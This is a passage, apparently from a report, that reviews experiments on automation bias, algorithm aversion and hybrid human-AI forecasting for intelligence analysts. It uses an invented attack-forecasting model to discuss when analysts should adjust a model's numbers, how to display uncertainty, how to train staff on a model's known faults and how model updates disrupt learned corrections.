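The largest experiment on a national security task is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, they received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

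People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a move from aversion to overconfidence and then to balanced judgement.

These rates are weak evidence for that interpretation, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Better evidence comes from the people who had done badly during practice. Among them, the rate of using the algorithm's advice accurately rose from around 50% to nearly 70% with more AI background. But the researchers could not assign people a background in AI, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The study also included few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

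In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
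| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the first row understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, and estimated that the advice misled cadets in 8.3% of those rounds and the public in 18.2%.

The second row probably overstates aversion. The article describes its 516 rounds as those in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the advice and the first answer agreed. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

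The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't show this. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft during practice compared with 52% for the public. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, so it doesn't show whether cadets are too ready to assume nothing is wrong when a model gives no warning.

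Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when told it was "still in testing". The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random under both descriptions, so the advice was no more reliable under one than the other. They still see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but a service that describes a model as well tested when it isn't could mislead its most conscientious staff.

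### Professionals who discount good advice

Rejecting a correct output can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) examines the same tendency in forecasting. According to Boston University's summary of the work, participants estimated a probability, such as the chance that a country would face sanctions for cyber attacks, and then received advice. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half were told it came from a person, although the advice was the same. In general, people gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

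Logg and colleagues report that experienced forecasters were the exception, relying on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did and becoming less accurate as a result. These forecasters worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of a problem that an intelligence service should expect, although it predates the recent improvement in AI forecasting. Professionals also have reason to be cautious about a number from an unnamed algorithm whose record they can't inspect.

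Some of what looks like algorithm aversion may be overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO members and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Someone who is too sure of her own estimate will give too little weight to any advice, whether from a model or a colleague. To distinguish overconfidence from algorithm aversion, a service can compare how far analysts revise their estimates when the same advice comes from a model and when it comes from a colleague.

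Asking analysts whether they trust the model is a poor substitute for this test. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) studied advice on geopolitical questions in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*. People preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

A run of false alarms can also cause aversion, but analysts who know a model's precision in advance can tell bad luck from a fault. If each alert has a 17% chance of being correct, ten in a row will be false about 15% of the time, even when the model is performing as well as it has in the past. Twenty false alerts in a row would happen only about 2% of the time and would be a good reason to check whether something had changed.

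Institutions can discount forecasts too, even if no individual analyst does. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence had not systematically adopted prediction markets and polls, which often forecast more accurately than traditional analysis. They identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Showing people evidence of the platforms' accuracy would remove only the last barrier.

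Professional incentives can also lead people to rely on a model they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending, but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. An intelligence analyst might similarly find it safer to repeat the model's 20% estimate than to explain later why she changed it. She would be deferring to the model because of how her institution assigns blame, which reminders of the model's limits would not change.

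### Whether a person and a model beat the better of the two

A service that pairs analysts with a model hopes they will do better together. The review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled the results of many experiments. It distinguishes augmentation, where the person does better with the AI than alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either does alone. On average, the review found no synergy, because the pair did worse than the better of the two did alone.

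A service with no model could benefit from augmentation. But if a service already has a model that forecasts better than its analysts, synergy is the right standard, because the service could use the model's forecasts unchanged. The review also notes that most research has looked at tools that suggest a decision, often with a confidence level or an explanation. The review is therefore less informative about cueing, where an alert leads to new collection.

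In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment closest to everyday intelligence work. They recruited 30 German soldiers and analysed the results of 29. Each soldier had half an hour to report on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using the same 50 news articles. Fourteen used an AI tool that answered questions from the articles, summarised them and marked names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

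The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the others. They did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, but not on those that called for an argument. In a second task, they rated the likelihood of various statements about the attack. Their ratings deviated about 18% less than the other soldiers' from those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without a time limit and taken almost four hours on average.

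This is evidence from a small sample of augmentation under time pressure. The tool found and condensed text but did not forecast anything, and the experiment did not test the AI working alone. Answers that agreed with the experts' could also have been wrong. Nitzl and colleagues did not plant wrong answers in the tool, so the experiment cannot show whether the soldiers would have noticed them. Three soldiers stopped relying on the automatic labels after seeing errors such as people marked as places, which may have been sensible. One of the four authors works for the AI company Aleph Alpha.

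### New experiments on hybrid forecasting

Studies of forecasting by groups that mix people and language models are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises work by Abels and Lenaerts on groups of two to 16 members, in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people's answers varied more, so their errors were more likely to cancel out. In earlier work by Schoenegger and colleagues, language models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they were shown the median human forecast.

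A little algebra shows why an inferior forecaster can still help. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average squared errors of two forecasters, measured from the true probability, and let C be the average product of their errors. If a service averages their forecasts, the average squared error is

(E₁ + E₂ + 2C) / 4

Suppose the model is typically off by 10 percentage points and the analyst by 14, and their errors are unrelated, so C is zero. The average of their forecasts is then typically off by about 8.6 points. If the service instead averages the model with a second one that is just as accurate but makes nearly the same errors, with a correlation of 0.9, the result is typically off by about 9.7 points. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

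Some researchers want to deliberately make a model's errors offset human errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), which uses 181 questions from ForecastBench, describes prompts that tell a language model to predict the direction of human error and adjust its forecast the opposite way. If analysts tend to say 30% when the true chance is 20%, the model would say 10%, and the average of the two would be 20%. But an intelligence service would have to avoid circulating the model's 10%, because anyone who read it as an ordinary forecast would underestimate the danger.

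How people work with the model may also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) placed 78 people in 26 teams of three and gave 14 of the teams access to one of four language models. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check an earlier guess, and some went back and forth with it. According to the title, people's abilities predicted the results, rather than the quality of the model. With an average of three or four teams per model, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between models. The researcher did not assign the working styles, so a style that seems to produce good forecasts may just be the one that able people choose.

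Forecasts don't always need human input. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast period was short. An attack forecast for the next seven days is also uncertain and short-term. But an intelligence service may have secret information about a militia that no model has, while a shop manager usually has much less information that is missing from the sales data.

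### When an analyst should change a better model's number

Even if the model forecasts better than the analyst overall, whether she should adjust its number depends on whether she has information that it lacks. Of the 100 district-weeks to which the model gives a 20% chance of attack, for example, the 25 in which the commander has ordered his men to move have a true chance of 64%, and the rest have a true chance of about 5%.

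| What the analyst does with the model's 20% | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.160 |
| Has the intercepts and changes it to 64% or 5% | 0.095 |
| Has the intercepts but overreacts, changing it to 95% or 1% | 0.121 |
| Has no new information and moves it up or down 10 points at random | 0.170 |
| Has no new information and moves it up or down 20 points at random | 0.200 |

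In the last two rows, the adjustments have nothing to do with the outcome and are as often up as down, so they raise the expected Brier score by their average square. An adjustment of 10 points adds 0.1², or 0.01, and one of 20 points adds 0.04. Such adjustments make the forecast worse even when they are small. Secret information is so valuable that the analyst can overreact to it and still improve on the model, but she then loses about 40% of the possible gain. That loss matters if most national security officials are overconfident.

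In practice, an analyst has intercepts for some districts and only impressions for the rest. If she adjusts every forecast, she does better than the model only when the gains where she has intercepts outweigh the losses elsewhere. If she makes random changes of 10 points elsewhere, she needs intercepts in more than about 13% of cases. With changes of 20 points, she needs them in more than 38%.

A service can avoid most of this loss by letting analysts adjust a forecast only when they can name evidence that the model did not have, such as a report from the listening post, a known fault in the model's data or a region where the model is documented to perform poorly. A general feeling that the district is tense does not justify an adjustment if it comes from newspapers that the model has already processed.

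The rule has two drawbacks. An experienced analyst may have noticed something real that she can't yet put into words, and analysts who want to change a number will usually find some evidence to cite. The service should therefore let her record an unexplained adjustment separately, without passing it on, and check later whether such adjustments would have helped.

With forecasts of 20%, that check would usually need about 50 cases to show that the intercepts help, and roughly 250 to show that random changes of 10 points do harm. Analysts may therefore go on making small, useless adjustments for years before the scores show that they are useless.

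### Recording a judgement before seeing the number

A common proposal is to have analysts write down their own estimate before they see the model's. The experiments above provide little evidence about whether this prevents automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft studies answered before receiving advice, so there was no comparison group. The pathologists also made their own assessments first, and they still abandoned correct ones in 38 cases. Making a prior judgement may reduce weak bias, because it requires the analyst to look at the evidence, but it doesn't eliminate strong bias.

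The argument for collecting analysts' own estimates before showing them the forecast is stronger when several analysts work on the same question. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research showing that AI advice can make individuals more accurate while making the crowd less accurate. Suppose five analysts are each off by 20 percentage points, with unrelated errors. Their average is off by about 9 points. If they all see the model's number first, each might be off by only 14 points, but they would share most of that error. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, their average would be off by about 13 points. If the service collects the independent estimates first, it can average them and still use the forecast to improve each analyst's judgment.

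When an alert has sent the analyst to the northern district, the service could hide the 20% figure and tell her only the place and the week, but she would still know that the model had flagged something.

It could hide even that by mixing the alerts with the random checks of places without alerts. If she received the 94 districts with alerts and 50 random ones in a single list, without marking which were which, about 11% of them would have an attack coming. She would have to judge each one on the classified evidence. This would take more of her time, and the random checks could no longer wait until the forecast week was over. Mixing the two would also be unsuitable for urgent alerts.

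Once an analyst has written down her own estimate, she can open the model's forecast, give a final probability and note why she changed her mind. The service can then compare all three numbers with the outcome. If her first estimates are more accurate than her final ones, she is deferring too much to the model. If the model's forecasts are more accurate than her final estimates, she is probably discounting the model too much or adding noise.

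### Showing how uncertain the model is

The analyst might trust the model more appropriately if the alert showed how reliable it is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it supported analysis. Bias was also greater when users could not see how confident the system was in each case. The first finding agrees with the chess experiment, in which showing players the best move made their later moves worse. For the northern district, the review's findings favour an alert such as "20%; about one in six alerts is correct; forecasts next to active fighting run high" over "attack likely".

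Explaining a model's errors can also increase unwarranted trust. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, yet they trusted it more when they were told why it might err. A note on a model's weaknesses may reassure readers that someone has already dealt with those weaknesses, so the note should say what to do differently, for example "check for an exercise before using this number".

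It is also unclear how closely people attend to a stated confidence level. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant improved human forecasts even when the researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why, but people may have benefited from the assistant's research and largely ignored how sure it sounded.

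Changing the format of a model's output can affect how much people rely on it. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) asked online volunteers to act as film executives and decide from posters which films to make. An AI adviser gave recommendations either in words ("likely") or as percentages. Hood also gave the volunteers tips that made some of them feel like experts. When the format changed between practice and the real task, those who did not feel like experts accepted more recommendations, while the change had little effect on those who did.

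The result appeared in two experiments, with 103 and 157 volunteers, but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance in the first. The volunteers were trying to match majority opinion, so Hood measured how much the adviser influenced them, not whether it misled them. An intelligence service that redesigns its alerts should still check whether new staff begin to accept more of them.

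### Letting analysts choose the explanation

Hood also tested explanations by recruiting 75 imagery analysts from the intelligence agencies to count four-door cars in blurry satellite images with the help of what they believed was an AI. Some saw only the count it selected. Others saw the results of six models, with statistics showing which one fitted best. Among the 47 who finished, the average error was about six cars with the simple output and about four with the detailed output.

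The detailed output seems to have helped without making people rely on the AI more. Both groups stayed about equally close to the AI's counts, which were random numbers centred on the right answer. The explanation may have helped by showing that the models disagreed. In the sample display, the six models counted between 4 and 26 cars in the same image, which gave the analyst a strong reason to count for herself. If so, the result supports showing uncertainty more than explaining how a model works.

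In the next experiment, 124 business analysts and editors from the US agency that handles satellite imagery counted errors in written passages. Half could choose between the simple and the detailed output, and Hood assigned one of the two to each of the others. About two-thirds of those with a choice took the simple output. Those who chose it did as well as people assigned the detailed one, so having a choice removed the disadvantage of the simple version.

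This result is uncertain. Of the people given a choice, 88.7% finished the task, compared with 45.2% of the others, so the finishers in the two groups may have differed in skill or patience. Hood also reports identical averages for errors and for how much people felt they relied on the AI, which suggests that one of them is a misprint. The difference in completion rates is clearer. Offering a choice is easy and seems to keep people engaged, which could be reason enough for a service to adopt it. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to believe a forecast, and a choice of display would do little for an analyst who has already read the contrary evidence and dismissed it.

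For that problem, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "epistemic friction", meaning features that slow the user down and make her think. They discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their decisions, and "defeaters", a philosophical term for considerations that undermine a reason for believing something. In the northern district, the software could prompt the analyst to explain why the silence on the radio had not lowered her final estimate of 20%, though it would need access to the classified record to do so. If every alert came with a prompt, analysts would soon answer without thinking, so the service should probably reserve it for cases where the analyst's estimate matches the model's despite evidence against it. It could use a similar prompt when she rejects an alert without naming any evidence the model lacked.

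## Training new staff on a model's known weaknesses

Because attacks are rare, a new analyst could work for a year with a model that forecasts them and still not know where it goes wrong. Onboarding, the training a person receives before working with a model, is meant to teach her this sooner through practice on the model's past errors. Researchers have tested several kinds of onboarding, mostly on members of the public doing short tasks such as finding traffic lights in blurred photographs. Some kinds helped and others made no difference.

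### What a trainee has to know

A hypothetical model underestimates the risk of attacks in remote rural districts because its developers trained it on press reports, and few journalists reach places without a mobile network. The service found the fault by comparing 1,000 past forecasts of a 10% chance of attack with its own classified records. All figures for this model are invented.

| Districts | Forecasts of 10% | Attacks | Observed frequency |
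|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All others | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The trainee has to learn that the model's forecasts for remote districts are too low. She also has to recognise such a district before anyone knows whether an attack is coming, and know what to do about the low forecast.

New analysts can use a warning about a model's weakness only if they can recognize when it applies, which the people who write the lesson can easily forget. "The model misses attacks that journalists don't report" is true, but an analyst can't apply it to an attack that hasn't happened yet. A warning based on whether a district has a mobile network would be usable, because the analyst can look that up. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people an information sheet that had this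 problem. It listed an AI's accuracy for images with more than five traffic lights (90%), one to four (62%) and none (86%). The task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so people would have needed the answer to know which figure applied.

When the invented model forecasts 10%, the observed rate is 25%. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, so the analyst should correct the forecast by multiplying its odds by three. If the same factor holds for lower forecasts, 3% becomes 8.5%. In the earlier example, a satellite image was worth requesting when the probability was above 4%, so she should now request one for a district she would otherwise have skipped. Forecasts that are too low often raise no alert, so she also has to check remote districts that have no alert.

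### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A general course on AI can explain how models learn from data and why they make mistakes, but it won't teach a trainee which districts this model gets wrong. There is also little evidence that general knowledge is enough, because neither aircraft experiment could isolate the effect of AI background or training.

An overall figure can hide differences between districts, as it did for cities and the countryside in the earlier example. A trainee who knows only the 13% figure will still greatly underestimate the danger in remote districts.

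A model's stated accuracy may not influence people's trust for long. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested how laypeople's trust responds to the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. According to a summary in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), stated accuracy affected trust significantly, but the effect faded quickly once people had watched the model at work.

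An accuracy figure is more useful when it describes the cases at hand. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. They told about half the participants how many it got right, but not which ones.

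| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People with the worst AI adviser ended five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses when its accuracy was not disclosed, but their accuracy did not fall when it was. People who received no accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever adviser they had, which explains why disclosure made little difference for the best one.

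Bhattacharya and colleagues say people's accuracy recovered after disclosure, but this is true only relative to each group's starting point. The two groups with the worst adviser finished at almost the same accuracy. The group without disclosure had started at about 31% and the group with disclosure at about 25%, a gap that could be due to chance.

The disclosed figure was also unusually specific, since it covered only the five transcripts in front of the participant. The AI, GPT-4, had been right on 56% of all 132 transcripts in the collection but on only one of these five, so the overall figure alone would have been a poor guide to them. The experiment therefore gives more support to telling trainees about the model's record in remote districts than about its overall record.

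### How people learn a pattern of errors

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how people discover an AI's faults for themselves. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also ask for the right answer, which earned nothing. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, so players profit only by learning when not to accept.

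In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before about the 45th round and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Her first rule was too narrow, but distrusting every small object would have been too broad.

Workers who played the game earned more when one combination of two features described all the model's errors than when it took two combinations. Their earnings also generally fell as the number of visible features increased. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the results probably overstate how well people learn. Each condition also had only 25 workers.

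Marvin's players found out after every round whether they had chosen well. An analyst on shift gets much less feedback. Over 20 forecasts that each give a remote district a 10% chance of an attack, she should see five attacks on average, instead of the two that the model implies. But about one analyst in 11 would see two or fewer by chance, and she might never hear about some attacks. Past cases can give her far more practice than her own shifts.

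People who understand a fault can sometimes work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers made an AI fail in certain situations. For example, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the AI better made better decisions about when to use it, and could position their own units to draw enemies out of that quarter. An analyst could similarly ask for collection in districts that the press doesn't reach. The study did not show that understanding caused the better results, since more skilled players may have understood the AI better. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

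### Teaching with examples and descriptions

In a 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about a simulated AI that answered questions on short passages. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music, and always wrong on others. Participants answered nine practice questions, and after each one they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two contrasting examples and wrote a rule about when to use the AI. On the test, they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

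Teaching produced no overall gain. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the correct answers, the 50 taught participants scored 58.2 and the 50 untaught participants scored 57.6. However, the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answers during the test. Taught participants scored higher than untaught ones on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but lower on questions they handed over to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

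Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. Those with the right rules scored about nine points higher than the rest, but this may be because people who are good at finding rules are also good at answering questions. A third group of 50 practised on examples chosen by another method, without the contrasting pairs, and only 14 of them found the right rules.

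Two years later, Mozannar and colleagues gave people the rule instead of asking them to find it. Their software searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. It measures how much a rule for the group would help:

gain = Σ (error from what people do now − error if they followed the rule), with the sum over the cases in the group.

If people already compensate for a fault, they need no lesson on it because the gain would be zero. A language model then describes each group of examples in words, such as clear highways at night. In each lesson, participants judge an example with the AI's help, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the description, the advice and more examples. They repeat any lessons they got wrong.

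Each condition in the experiment had about 50 people. The table gives their accuracy on two tasks, finding traffic lights and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
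| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). They had no effect on the exam questions, where the AI was far better than the people and its explanations often already showed that it was uncertain. Live recommendations to use or ignore the AI brought no significant gain on either task.

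The group without lessons had also received the information sheet, including the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image, so the lessons helped people who already had a list of weaknesses. This suggests that a service should do more than hand new staff its written record. The evidence is less clear on which part of the lessons helped. A simpler version, with practice and feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

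Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had more success showing people information during the task. They recruited 225 people to identify fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second used an AI and was told it was 90% accurate. A third was given the same AI and the same figure, but also saw a short note on the AI's accuracy whenever a case was one of two types on which it performed poorly.

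Cabrera and colleagues found that these notes can significantly improve accuracy. People corrected more of the AI's errors where there was a note, and tended to rely on the AI more where there was none. Both AI groups had the same overall figure, so this is direct evidence that information about where the AI is weak helps beyond what that figure provides. The benefit depended on the task. A note helps little if the error is already obvious, or if the person can't find the right answer after learning that the AI may be wrong.

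Cabrera and colleagues' notes may have worked better than the live recommendations because they gave the AI's accuracy and left the decision to the person. But the tasks differed, and Mozannar and colleagues point out that the notes described simulated AIs. Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping the notes short, practical and limited to common or serious faults, because people start to ignore constant warnings. For the invented model, a note could read "Forecasts are too low where there is no mobile network. Multiply the odds by three and check recent imagery."

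### Why a cautious display taught calibration

Trainees also have to learn how certain to be in their own judgements. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 preprint, tested whether people can learn this by seeing a model's predictions. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was cancerous. They judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing a model's prediction after each. In the final test, they saw neither answers nor predictions.

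All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy because it was trained on people's averaged judgements. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and usually close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the predicted cell type.

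Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. Among the novices who saw it, the average calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other groups' hardly changed. When these novices rated a cell 90% likely to be cancerous, they were right roughly two-thirds of the time before seeing the model and about three-quarters of the time afterwards.

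The difference in skill between the model and the novices explains this. The novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were either at most 10% or at least 90%. Probabilities that extreme can be reasonable for a model that is right 94% of the time, but a novice who copies them will be badly overconfident. The cautious display showed a level of certainty closer to what the novices' skill justified.

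Participants did not learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about three to four percentage points in all three groups, and the cautious display gave no clear additional help in telling the cells apart. Participants seem to have become less certain in general. A display of this kind could therefore help an overconfident trainee, but it would not teach her to treat remote districts differently.

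Using the method for attack forecasts would need care. Half of the cells in the study were cancerous, so becoming more cautious meant moving towards 50%. Attacks occur in only 2% of district-weeks, so a trainee who moved her estimates towards 50% would badly overestimate the danger. Caution here usually means staying closer to the base rate. The preprint also recommends keeping the accurate probabilities available and labelling any version that instructors have altered for teaching. Participants completed only one session, so it is not known whether the improvement lasts.

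### A training sequence for the invented model

A course on a model that underrates rural attacks could begin with 60 past cases, each covering one district for one week. Instructors would rebuild each file as it stood on the Monday of that week, without later reports. The trainee would write down her own probability of an attack and what she would ask collectors to find. She would then see the model's forecast, revise her estimate and learn what happened. A random set of 60 cases would contain only about one attack, so instructors might include 20 cases with attacks. They should tell trainees this, because trainees could otherwise come to expect an attack in a third of all weeks.

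Trainees learn little about a model's accuracy from the outcome of one case. If a remote district has a 25% chance of attack in a given week and the model's forecast is lower, the forecast will still look right three times out of four because no attack happens. After each case, the instructor should therefore show the record for all similar cases, such as 50 attacks in 200 weeks.

The trainee next compares pairs of cases. In the first pair, two districts have the same 10% forecast and the same number of recorded clashes, but only one has a mobile network and local newspapers. In the second pair, both districts are rural, but one is on a main road with good press coverage, and its forecasts have been accurate. The second pair keeps her from concluding that the model fails everywhere in the countryside. She writes the rule in her own words, and the instructor checks it against new cases.

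Instructors also plant errors in some practice outputs. They might count one clash twice, or lower a forecast to 1% when imagery shows a crowded truck depot. The lowered forecast gives trainees practice in checking districts with no alert. Instructors should reveal every planted error at the end of the session, so that no trainee starts the job believing the model has a fault it doesn't have.

During supervised shifts, the trainee works on live forecasts while an experienced analyst judges the same cases separately. They compare their reasons because outcomes may take months to emerge. A correct lesson can also seem wrong for a while. If the weekly chance of an attack in a district is 25%, there will still be no attack for five weeks in a row about 24% of the time. The supervisor can counter this false impression by showing the results for all remote districts together.

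The final test uses 40 files the trainee has not seen, from another province and year. Each has a forecast of 10% and no other strong evidence, and half cover remote areas. The instructor compares the trainee's average estimate for the remote files with the average for the rest, because each group of 20 contains too few attacks for a reliable accuracy score.

| Average estimate, remote districts | Average estimate, other districts | Likely explanation |
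|---|---|---|
| 24% | 11% | She has learned the lesson |
| 10% | 10% | She follows the model everywhere |
| 24% | 24% | She distrusts the model everywhere |

Experiments support some of these steps better than others.

| Step | What experiments have shown | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Judging cases before seeing the output | The 2021 teaching experiment and the blood-cell experiment used this order | That it works better than another order |
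| Contrasting pairs and a stated rule | More people found the right rule with pairs; lessons with stated rules helped on one task out of two | That they help with rare events |
| Planted errors | People who understood planted faults made better use of an AI | That practice on planted errors improves later work |
| Supervised shifts | No direct test in these studies | The whole step |
| Test on unseen cases | Teaching brought no clear gain on topics outside the lessons, though there were few such questions | The format and the pass mark |
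| Retraining after an update | Some updates make teams perform worse | That retraining prevents this |

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence or used intelligence analysts. Before adopting the course, a service could randomly assign some new staff to take it and others to read only the written record, then give both groups the final test.

### When an update changes the faults

Suppose the developers add satellite detections of fires to the model, and its forecasts for remote districts become accurate. Where the old version gave 10%, the new one gives 25%. An analyst who still multiplies the odds by three will arrive at 50%, twice the true chance. The new version may also treat burning crop stubble as a sign of fighting and overestimate the risk in farming districts after the harvest, an error her training did not cover.

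In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how updates to an AI adviser called Marvin affected people playing a game with it. Players completed 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the players' results improved. When it introduced errors in new places, teams did worse than with no update, because players had to relearn when to trust Marvin. The game was abstract, but players got feedback after every round. Analysts wait much longer for outcomes, so they could keep applying an outdated correction for months after an update.

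Ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions were better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. Most updates add less new data than this, so they may cause fewer new errors.

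Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

Because a single probability is neither right nor wrong, an intelligence service could check an update by running the old and new versions of the model on the same past cases. It would compare each version's forecasts with observed frequencies in every area where the model is known to be weak and across the other main groups of cases. Before the new version goes live, the service should give staff a short notice of which corrections to stop using and which to start using, followed by practice cases and a test. Experienced analysts need this training as much as new ones,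 because they have used the old corrections for longer.

### Distrust, secrecy and lost practice

Teaching new staff about a model's faults could make them distrust all its forecasts. For the invented model, this would be worse than not knowing about the fault. An analyst who leaves every forecast at 10% is 15 points too low in 200 of the 1,000 cases. If she raises them all to 25%, she is 15 points too high in the other 800, which adds four times as much to her expected Brier score. A service that cares much more about missed attacks than false alarms might still prefer that she raise them all.

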